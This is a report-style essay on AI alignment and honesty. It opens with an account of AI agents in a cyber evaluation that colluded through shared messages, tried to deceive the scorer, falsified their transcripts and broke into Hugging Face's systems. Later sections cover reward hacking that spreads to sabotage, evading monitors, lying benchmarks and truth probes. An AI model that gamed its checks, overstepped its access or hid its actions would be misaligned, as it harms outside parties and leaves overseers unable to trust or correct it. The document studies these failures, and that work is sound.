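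The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. To prove success, an agent submits a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

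Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared software store, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also reported that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

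Greenblatt (2026) notes in his summary of the investigation that the agents worked out within four hours how the test generated its flags. Any of them could then produce the right answer without doing the task. But they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, and others tried to falsify the record of their actions.

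That search led them to Hugging Face on 11 July. About 700 agents joined the attack and used exposed login details and flaws in the company's software to get into part of its production systems. They copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

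OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks online. METR found that they seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. It had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
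| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

By the same classification, about 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 by solutions or records. METR's account fits the sequence of events better, because the agents could already produce the flags. But the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

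### What better knowledge would have changed

The agents already knew most of what they needed to behave as OpenAI wanted, so telling them what it wanted would have added little. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

The agents' most important false belief was that the scorer read transcripts. It didn't, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. If the agents had known this, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face and might not have done so. But they would then have cheated easily, and OpenAI would have credited its models with a skill they hadn't shown. Some agents also hoped, without good evidence, that Hugging Face hosted part of the test. Correcting that belief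 might only have led them to attack another system.

Better knowledge could have prevented this break-in, but it wouldn't have changed the agents' aim, because they were already trying to get a passing score on tasks they believed they couldn't do.

OpenAI traces this aim partly to training. When it searched the written reasoning from earlier training runs, it found that cheating had become more common as the runs went on. In one case, an agent had to set a post on a mock social media site to show a particular time, but the site had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Scores like this one were badly chosen, and what the models learned from them carried over to a test whose instructions explicitly ruled out such methods. The incident therefore probably combines both kinds of fault, a wrong score in training and a wrong aim that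 persisted afterwards.

### Did the agents misjudge what was permitted?

The agents may instead have been mistaken about the rules. A month before METR's report, Fortune (2026) suggested that they may not even have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If so, the failure is closer to one of grounding. The agents would have been trying to do what OpenAI wanted but would have been wrong about what that was, like Christiano's assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges.

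Several facts support this. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so an agent can't treat hacking itself as a sign that something is wrong. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and METR says that the agents may have taken requests on the message board as instructions. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The first agent seems to have recognised some limits, although it asked the wrong authority for permission.

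In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also gave agents on ExploitGym the harness and standing instructions it uses in its products. These instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds. The agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. One would expect this result if the agents had simply lacked a clear statement of the rules.

The agents' own reasoning suggests that ignorance does not explain all of their behaviour. In the samples that METR checked, agents often wrote that their behaviour was unintended, and METR found none that had decided the attack was part of the task. At least 20 percent of the agents in its full set showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts. An agent that thinks its methods are allowed has little reason to hide them, although these agents were almost always trying to fool the automatic scorer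 and rarely a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

The result of the experiment with standing instructions has another explanation. An instruction to stay within bounds can inform an agent that doesn't know the rule, but it can also give more weight to a rule that the agent knows and would otherwise override. Some agents, especially those that arrived late and received an assignment, may well have misjudged what was permitted. But the agents that wrote that the attack was out of scope and then joined it can't have made that mistake. METR looked for such statements in only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, so the proportions are uncertain.

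### How reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

OpenAI's findings about training show a positive correlation, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic made such a comparison in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model additional documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where they knew cheating would work.

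The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. In one test, the team asked the model to help write a program for detecting reward hacking. In 12 percent of attempts, the model sabotaged the work, which would have made cheating like its own harder to catch.

Some training runs changed only the prompt, telling the model that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its misbehaviour in the other tests was 75 to 90 percent lower. Since the rewards were the same with either prompt, the reward alone can't explain the wider misbehaviour. A plausible interpretation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to act against people's wishes in general, whereas it learns something narrower when cheating is allowed.

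The results show that flawed scoring on one kind of task can change a model's behaviour on very different ones. The figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately taught the model about cheating and picked tasks with known flaws.

### Changing what the model learns to aim at

Preference training, the method used on InstructGPT, is the most widely used remedy. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied it to the model that had learned to cheat, using ordinary conversational prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The training had changed its aims, or at least its behaviour, only in the kind of situation that the raters saw. A developer who tested the model only by chatting with it would have thought the problem was solved.

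OpenAI now plans to add reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, including on long tasks and in exchanges between agents. It will also set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. These measures address the gap that the Anthropic experiment exposed, but OpenAI hasn't yet reported whether they work.

Developers can also train a model on written principles. Unlike a rater's choice between two answers, a written rule includes a reason, which the model can apply to cases no rater has seen. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a short set of rules against covert action, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Across a wide range of tests that differed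 from the training examples, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

Part of this improvement may have come from the models suspecting a test. They sometimes wrote that they were probably being tested, and they took fewer covert actions when they did. The researchers confirmed the link by removing these remarks from the models' written reasoning, which made covert actions more common. A model that follows the rules because it suspects a test may stop following them when it no longer suspects one. The July agents show a related weakness, because they could state the relevant rule and still find reasons to set it aside.

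### Helping people judge and investigate

Training on people's judgements can't work well where people can't tell good work from bad. If an agent writes 10,000 lines of code, a rater may miss a hidden shortcut and approve the code, and training will then reinforce the shortcut. Researchers therefore look for ways to help people judge work they can't check alone. These methods are meant to make the reward a better measure of what people want, so they affect the model's aims only indirectly.

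Debate is one such method. Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. Two language models that had the text argued for opposing answers and could support their claims with quotations that a program had verified. Human judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debate. But each question had a known answer in a fairly short text. If people disagree about whether an agent's week of work served its user, there may be no passage that settles the question.

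An audit is a search for a wrong aim in a finished model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model which responses reward models score highly and trained it to produce them, even when users wouldn't want them. For example, the model had learned from its training text that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that found the hidden objective had access to the model's parameters and training data, and their methods included searching its internal states for recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and didn't find the objective.

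The result shows that access to a model's internals and training data can be valuable. But the researchers had planted the objective through documents describing it, and a searcher could find those documents. An aim that arises gradually from thousands of flawed scores may leave no such evidence. Even after finding a wrong aim, developers still have to retrain the model or decide not to use it.

Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out, which is much easier to interpret than its internal states. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after learning what to look for. Monitoring also depends on models continuing to write their plans down. The July agents tried to falsify records of their actions but made little effort to disguise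 their reasoning.

Many of the transcripts from July ran to millions of tokens, far more than the investigators could read. METR therefore gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of $400,000. This was a practical trial of automated alignment research, in which AI systems help find and correct wrong aims in other AI systems. METR says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without the copies.

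The copies made factual mistakes, and some of their errors may have come from wrong aims. One reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and another overlooked a large amount of data. The copies also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were examining. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. This could have been poor judgement, but GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR found no specific case of deliberate deception but says it can't rule it out. Automating the research can make it faster, but people then need an independent way to check the aims of the model doing it.

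### A predictor without goals

All these remedies try to give an agent better aims or to detect bad ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), instead propose building a system with no aims of its own. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world but wouldn't act to change it. In this report's terms, they want as much factual grounding as possible without an agent whose goals need aligning.

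The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. The system doesn't commit itself to a single theory. It weights each theory by how probable the data make it:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose someone asks whether a change to a hospital's computer system will cause a failure (the figures are invented). One theory has a probability of 0.7 and predicts failure with a probability of 0.9. Another has a probability of 0.3 and predicts failure with a probability of 0.1. The answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66 percent. If the evidence doesn't favour either theory, the answer reflects that uncertainty.

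An ordinary pretrained model tends to repeat popular myths, such as the claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains. A Scientist AI would try to explain why people write this, and one possible explanation would be that many people are mistaken. It would also learn to predict without being rewarded for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that this removes the pressure that produces goals such as getting a passing score by any available means.

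The main objection is that people want work done, and a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program could repeatedly query it for the command most likely to make all the tests pass, run that command and feed back the result. The whole system would then pursue a goal even though the predictor had none, and the command most likely to succeed might well be one that deletes the failing tests. Companies that compete to sell useful agents have a strong incentive to build this loop or to keep training agents as they do now.

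Bengio and colleagues accept that people will keep building agents and suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the harness would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. OpenAI already uses a simpler arrangement, in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions. In preliminary trials on records from July, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined. That reviewer is an ordinary language model, so it may share the agent's faults. A Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this, but nobody has yet shown that training can produce a highly capable predictor that is free of goals. People would also still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept.

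## Telling a mistake from a dishonest answer

One copy of GPT-5.6 Sol told METR's investigators about nonexistent differences between two datasets. The false report alone doesn't show whether the copy had misread the data or misrepresented them. To tell which, we need to know the truth, the model's best internal answer, and what the model states. Grounding has failed if the internal answer differs from the truth, and honesty has failed if the statement differs from the internal answer.

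A model can be both mistaken and dishonest, and on a yes-or-no question its answer will then be true. Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's AI assistant whether a used car has been in an accident. The car hasn't, but a misfiled record leads the assistant to conclude that it has. Because the assistant aims to sell the car, it tells the buyer that there was no accident, which is true.

A test that counts only true statements can therefore miss large changes in accuracy and honesty. Suppose an older and a newer version of the assistant each answer 100 questions of this kind (the figures are invented):

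| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Right internal answer, states it | 45 | 50 |
| Right internal answer, states the opposite | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong internal answer, states it | 45 | 8 |
| Wrong internal answer, states the opposite | 5 | 2 |
| Accuracy (right internal answers) | 50% | 90% |
| Honesty (states its internal answer) | 90% | 58% |
| True statements | 50% | 52% |

The newer version is much more accurate and much less honest, but a buyer who checked its statements would notice almost no difference. The two versions also need different remedies, since better records could remove 45 of the older version's 50 false statements but only 8 of the newer version's 48.

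### Putting a belief under pressure

Anyone can look up whether a car has crashed, but nobody can look up a model's internal answer. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, infer it from what a model answers when it has no reason to lie. They built 1,500 examples, each around a statement with one open value, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 percent). The test has three steps:

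1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false. For example, the prompt may privately supply a fact and encourage the model to tell the user otherwise, or it may ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods.
2. In separate, neutral conversations, the researchers ask the model about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. (They skip this step when the first prompt already contains the fact.)
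3. A second language model works out which value each reply commits to, and a program compares the values. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, it counts as a lie. Comparing the belief with the truth gives the model's accuracy.

The table below shows some of the results, all for models from early 2025 or before. The fourth column is what remains after the second and third.

| Model | States its belief | Lies | Evades or has no clear belief | Accuracy |
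|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. Training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly).

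The second correlation is only weak evidence that larger models were less honest. The honesty score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie, and the tiny Llama model scored 87 percent while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73. But the Llama model mostly evaded the question or had no stable belief to contradict. Among the cases in which a model either stated its belief or lied, the Llama model lied in 49 percent and Claude in 36 percent. When Ren and colleagues recalculated the trend without the examples in which a model had no belief, the correlation was still negative but weaker. It disappeared on a stricter measure, for which they ran every pressure prompt ten times. The data do support the claim that larger models weren't more honest.

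Some later models score far higher. Scale AI's *MASK* (2025), a ranking based on the 500 examples that the researchers kept private, gave Claude Sonnet 4 an honesty score of 95 percent in September 2025. Human contributors wrote the prompts to make a set of 2024 models lie, so part of the gain may come from the prompts being less suited to newer models. Not all recent models score this high. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public examples on 12 models and reported honesty scores of 58 for Kimi-K2.5 and 55 for a Gemma 4 model. It also tested the models in a game where an impostor deceives the other players. Kimi won 66.7 percent of its games as the impostor and Gemma won 36.5 percent, so models with similar honesty scores can differ greatly in how well they deceive.

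### What a MASK lie shows

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept. MASK measures the contradiction and infers the intention from the scenario. To check this, the team asked GPT-4o after each reply whether it had told the truth, using a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 percent of cases. This gives the method some support, but a model that can recognise a falsehood afterwards may not have used that knowledge when it wrote the sentence, just as a person who writes "their" for "there" can spot the error later.

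A reply can also mislead without contradicting the one statement that MASK checks. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) had a language model read whole conversations and judge whether the tested model was lying. The judging model often found lies in conversations that MASK had labelled honest, and the researchers often agreed when they read the examples themselves. They consider this a smaller problem for using MASK to compare models than for using it to label particular replies.

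A model can also be dishonest while doing what its user wants. About half of the prompts on disinformation ask for it directly, and a model that writes a false press release on request is being dishonest towards the public. In a study of lie detection by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implied that the user would misuse the right ones. Its developers may well want it to withhold dangerous information, but it could do that by openly refusing, which wouldn't misinform an innocent user.

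Still, there is evidence that honesty has more to do with a model's aims than with its knowledge. Ren and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, some involving honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and others dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that more strongly preferred the honest outcomes lied less on the MASK benchmark.

### Missing knowledge and unexpressed knowledge

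MASK has to infer what a model believes. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs*, instead trained a model not to state facts it had already shown it knew. They asked more than 4,000 questions about cities, films, sports players and songs, and treated a fact as known if the original model answered correctly. They then used preference training to make the model answer some of the known questions wrongly and others evasively, while still answering the rest correctly. They called the trained-in failures "deception", and called wrong answers to questions the original model had also got wrong "hallucination".

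The training might have erased the facts, so the team tried to recover them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's trained restrictions. These prompts rephrased or disguised the question without supplying the answer. In 75.4 percent of the deception cases, at least one jailbreak elicited the right answer, and the team kept only those cases for its later experiments.

A classifier then read the model's internal state at the name of the city or film in the question, before the model began to answer. It distinguished known facts from unknown ones with about 90 percent accuracy. It was much worse at predicting what the model would do with a known fact, and mislabelled as deception 44.5 percent of the questions that the model went on to answer correctly.

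Next, the team altered the model's internal state while it was answering, a technique known as steering. This restored the correct answer in 47 percent of the evasive cases and about 45 percent of the deliberately wrong ones. These rates are generous, because the team tried 35 settings on each question and needed only one to work. Under the same test, the success rate for hallucinations was close to zero.

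This is good evidence that wrong answers that look identical can have different causes. It tells us less about deception in ordinary use, because the researchers had trained these models to answer particular questions wrongly, and the experiment did not require a motive. The comparison also favours the expected result. The researchers had shown that some prompt would produce the right answer in each deception case, but they did not require the same test for hallucinations. The original model may have stored some of the "unknown" facts but failed to produce them the one time it was asked.

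Steering can also make a model more honest when nobody has trained it to lie. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering raised the MASK honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6 to 81.2 percent. Steering gave the model no new facts, so the improvement must have come from how it used the facts it already had.

### When the right answer comes second

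Lu and colleagues treat a fact as either present or absent. But a model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the right answer can be present even when the model outputs a wrong one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for such cases in nine Qwen and Llama models that had been trained to follow instructions. They asked short factual questions, always took the most probable token, and added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct answer.

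In one example, the correct answer is St Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115. Together, all the correct first tokens had a probability of about 0.50. But the most probable token was "Mos", at 0.312, so the model gave a wrong answer.

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the correct beginnings had a total probability of at least 0.2. Commitment failures made up 16 percent of the wrong answers from the smallest models and 47 percent of those from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They conclude that larger models "misfire more often on what they know".

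The counts don't support so strong a conclusion. In about 80 percent of commitment failures, the model's first token was a correct one and the answer went wrong afterwards. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, even if the model favoured Adam Levine from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate these possibilities. The stricter group, where even the first token was wrong, makes up only 2.9 to 10.2 percent of all wrong answers.

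Even in that group, the right answer usually wasn't the most probable one. On average, the wrong token alone was 1.13 times as probable as all the correct beginnings combined in the smallest instruction-trained models, and about 1.5 times as probable in the largest. If the best internal answer is the one with the highest probability, these models had the wrong answer and grounding had failed, even though they gave the right answer some probability.

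In the St Basil's Cathedral case, by contrast, the correct answer had more total probability than the wrong one and lost only because it was divided among several names. By the three-part test, this gap between the internal answer and the statement is formally a failure of honesty. But the model gained nothing by it, and the gap came from the rule for choosing a token, so "slip" is a better word for it than "lie". Removing a reward for wrong answers from the prompt should make lies rarer but leave slips about as common. Slips are also simpler to fix. Yeom and colleagues suggest, but haven't fully tested, adding up the probabilities of an answer's different names before choosing.

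### Is hallucination itself a wrong aim?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think hallucination involves more than a lack of knowledge. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that hallucinations reveal "both a limitation and a misalignment".

Their example is a legal brief. A lawyer's brief cites real cases and never says that its writer doesn't know the case law. When a model knows no suitable precedent, inventing a case makes its output look more like a real brief than admitting ignorance would, so training on text favours invention. A user can tell the model to say when it doesn't know. But the model may then write like a lawyer who would admit ignorance but happens to know the precedent, and so still produce a confident-sounding brief instead of the usable one the user wants.

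In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that training gave the model a disposition nobody intended, whatever the mechanism, and not that the model literally wants to imitate lawyers. This makes their argument easier to accept but weaker, because alignment in Christiano's sense depends on what a system is trying to do, which the footnote leaves open. If every unintended disposition counted as misalignment, a model's tendency to miscount the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" would count too.

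They are right, though, that ignorance doesn't fully explain an invented case. A model that doesn't know of a precedent could say so instead. GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA when it could decline to answer, even though its knowledge was the same. So whether a model guesses depends partly on its dispositions and instructions, which training and prompts can change.

To apply the three-part test here, we have to count the model's confidence as part of its internal answer. Suppose a model writing a brief has only 5 percent confidence in its best guess at a precedent, a case called *Carson v. Haddonfield* that does not exist. The nonexistent precedent is a failure of grounding. Citing it without any warning is a failure of honesty, because the citation implies far more confidence than the model has. If the model had been 95 percent confident, the same citation would be an honest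 mistake.

A reader commenting on a 2026 Redwood Research blog post about the misalignment of current models asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. The reader, who had run into similar problems with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, added that a model would ideally report that it lacks an ability, but that recognising this is itself an ability today's models largely lack. On this view, an agent that wrongly reports that it has finished a repair may be unable to judge its own work rather than dishonest.

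An experiment cited by Yona and colleagues fits this reply. Models trained to confess when they had intentionally broken safety rules didn't confess their hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't report an error that it doesn't internally represent. Another possible explanation is that the habit of confessing broken rules doesn't extend to factual questions.

A developer can test whether an agent's false report was a mistake. Suppose an agent says it has repaired a program, but two tests still fail. The developer can give the program and the test results to a fresh copy of the same model, which didn't do the work, and ask whether the repair succeeded. If the copy also misses the failures, inability to detect them is a good explanation. If the copy finds them easily, the model is able to detect them, though the first agent may have been careless. The developer could then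 check whether false reports become rarer when the agent gets no reward for success. If the agent was merely careless, they should be about as common as before.

### Can a probe find what a model takes to be true?

Telling a mistake from a dishonest answer would be easier if researchers could read the model's internal answer directly. They have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and these often work almost perfectly on statements like those used in training. Researchers disagree about whether such a probe detects truth or something that happened to correlate with it in the training examples.

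*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple positive statements and then tested them on negated versions. From the model's fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on the positive statements. But on the negated ones, the probes for layers 4 to 10 labelled almost all true statements false and almost all false ones true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Tests on positive statements alone would not have revealed this difference between layers.

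Probes can also fail when the kind of falsehood changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 for several kinds of truth and lying. Each scored above 0.95 on its own kind, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes for ordinary kinds of truth worked on one another's examples but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on lies in settings that reverse the usual expectations scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, well below chance. These failures matter because a safety monitor has to catch lies its designers didn't foresee.

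The poor carry-over of truth probes is not enough to support Yona and colleagues' conclusion that the information needed to separate truth from error is often missing from the model. In the same study, one probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so there was a common signal that the narrower probes had missed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies one way this can happen. Suppose that in every training example the model gives the answer its instructions call for, and that answer is always true. The labels "true" and "called for by the instructions" then apply to the same examples, so a probe can learn either. If the instructions later call for a false answer, a probe that learned the second label will fail, even though another probe could still read the truth from the same internal state.

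Perfect results need the same suspicion. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to detect lying in a small Qwen model, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject scored a perfect 1.000 on both of the others. The paper warns that the probe may have picked up a difference in how the honest and lying responses were worded. The small dataset and the absence of errors make that a serious possibility.

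Researchers have several ways to find a model's internal answer, and these can disagree. The hospital's assistant might answer "4 grams" in a neutral conversation, yet give "8" the highest probability when its prompt includes the misprinted protocol. By MASK's method, its "8 grams" would contradict its belief and count as a lie. By Yeom and colleagues' measure, 8 was its best answer at that moment, so it made a mistake. The second verdict seems right if the assistant changed its answer because it trusted the protocol, which is why Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that offer a model new evidence. Real documents often offer new evidence, so outside a benchmark a researcher can't assume that a model's answer in one conversation is still its belief in the next.

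## Misunderstanding what the user means

A model can know the relevant facts, report them honestly and try to help, but still do harm because it misreads a request. Suppose the owner of an architecture firm is running out of disk space and tells an agent, "Delete the old files in the Hill Street folder." She means the drawings that newer versions have replaced. The agent takes "old" to mean unchanged for a year. It permanently deletes 212 files, including 14 signed contracts, and truthfully reports that it deleted 212 files that hadn't changed for a year.

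This looks like a failure of grounding, because the agent was wrong about what the owner meant. It also looks like a failure of alignment, because the agent did something she didn't want. To prevent a repeat, a developer has to know which it was.

### How people settle what they mean

*Grounding in Communication*, by the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), describes conversation as joint work on common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the speakers share. Saying something isn't enough to add it to the common ground. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". Clark and Brennan hold that Alan hadn't succeeded in asking his question until Barbara understood it.

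On their account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The evidence may be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh" or a nod, a suitable next step such as an answer to a question, or continued attention. A listener who is unsure can ask for clarification, as Barbara did. After a misunderstanding, one of the speakers can repair it, for example by saying "No, I meant the other one."

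Understanding is never perfect, so people aim for a level "sufficient for current purposes". They also try to keep their combined effort low. It often takes less work to say something rough and let the listener ask than to write a perfect instruction. The owner's short request was reasonable because she could have relied on a human assistant to ask if it was unclear.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, apply the same idea to phrases that pick something out, such as "the old files". The speaker offers a phrase, and the two people repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. An assistant might have asked, "The drawings we've replaced?", and the owner might have answered, "Yes, but keep the contracts." The agent deleted the files without this exchange, so the owner had no evidence of how it had understood her until it reported back, after the contracts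 were gone.

### How often models ask

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that compared GPT-3.5 with people at the same points in the same conversations. The experiment used 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 was given the conversation so far and wrote its own reply. GPT-4 then labelled clarifying questions, follow-up questions (which seek further information) and plain acknowledgements in both the human and model turns.

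| Share of turns containing the act | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: clarifying question | 3.1% | 0% |
| Emotional support: follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Emotional support: acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| English lessons: clarifying question | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| English lessons: follow-up question | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| English lessons: acknowledgement | 16.6% | 5.7% |
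| Persuasion: clarifying question | 0.3% | 0% |
| Persuasion: follow-up question | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| Persuasion: acknowledgement | 6.1% | 1.8% |

On average, the model's turns were 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. But the gap was uneven, and GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the English teachers did.

To see whether training was a cause, the team also trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on example conversations and then on preference pairs. The example conversations did not measurably change how well the model's acts matched people's, but preference training made the match worse the longer it went on. The preference data may explain this, because 18.4 percent of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8 percent of the preferred ones. The match worsened mainly in timing. After preference training, the model acknowledged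 its partner more often, but its choice of when to do so agreed less well with people's, after allowing for chance.

Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't make it ask them at the right time. When instructed to ask questions where necessary, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3 percent of its turns in the emotional support conversations, up from 10.8 percent and well above the human rate. It also began to ask a few clarifying questions, but their timing matched that of people's clarifying questions no better than chance.

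Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) later studied real users in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. They analysed 55,344 conversations with OpenAI models from the public WildChat collection and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled the acts, which now included repairs and "overresponses", replies that contain more than the user reasonably asked for.

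The paper's headline claim that models are three times less likely than humans to clarify compares the models with their users, who asked for clarification in 6 percent of their turns while the models did so in 2 percent. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked in 2 percent of their turns, so the figure doesn't show that models ask less than people in the same role. The rate of repairs is better evidence of a difference, since users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns with models and 3 percent with human assistants. The models also overresponded in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. The tasks in the collections differed, which may account for part of these gaps.

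In WildChat, the probability that a user would correct or restate something was 12 percent at the start of a conversation and 30 percent right after a turn where the user had done so. An early misunderstanding may make later ones more likely, but a difficult request could also cause them all.

Shaikh and colleagues turned 1,740 of the WildChat requests into a test called Rifts. Some of the requests call for a clarifying question, some for a follow-up question, and the rest for just an answer. The seven models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just answered in about 96 percent of the cases where that was right, but asked a question in only about 2 percent of the cases that called for one. The test relies on predictions of how users would continue the conversation, learned from users' reactions to older OpenAI models, and some of its labels are debatable. For example, it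 counts a clarifying question as the right response to "What causes tailbone pain?", although a list of common causes would be a sensible reply.

A model may fail to ask for clarification because it doesn't notice that a request is ambiguous, or it may notice and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these cases with 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When they asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, most recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, but the same models nearly always answered when asked to answer the questions. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

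The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success at recognising ambiguity came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". The prompt requested an answer, which discourages clarifying questions. The ten models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models of late 2026 ask more often.

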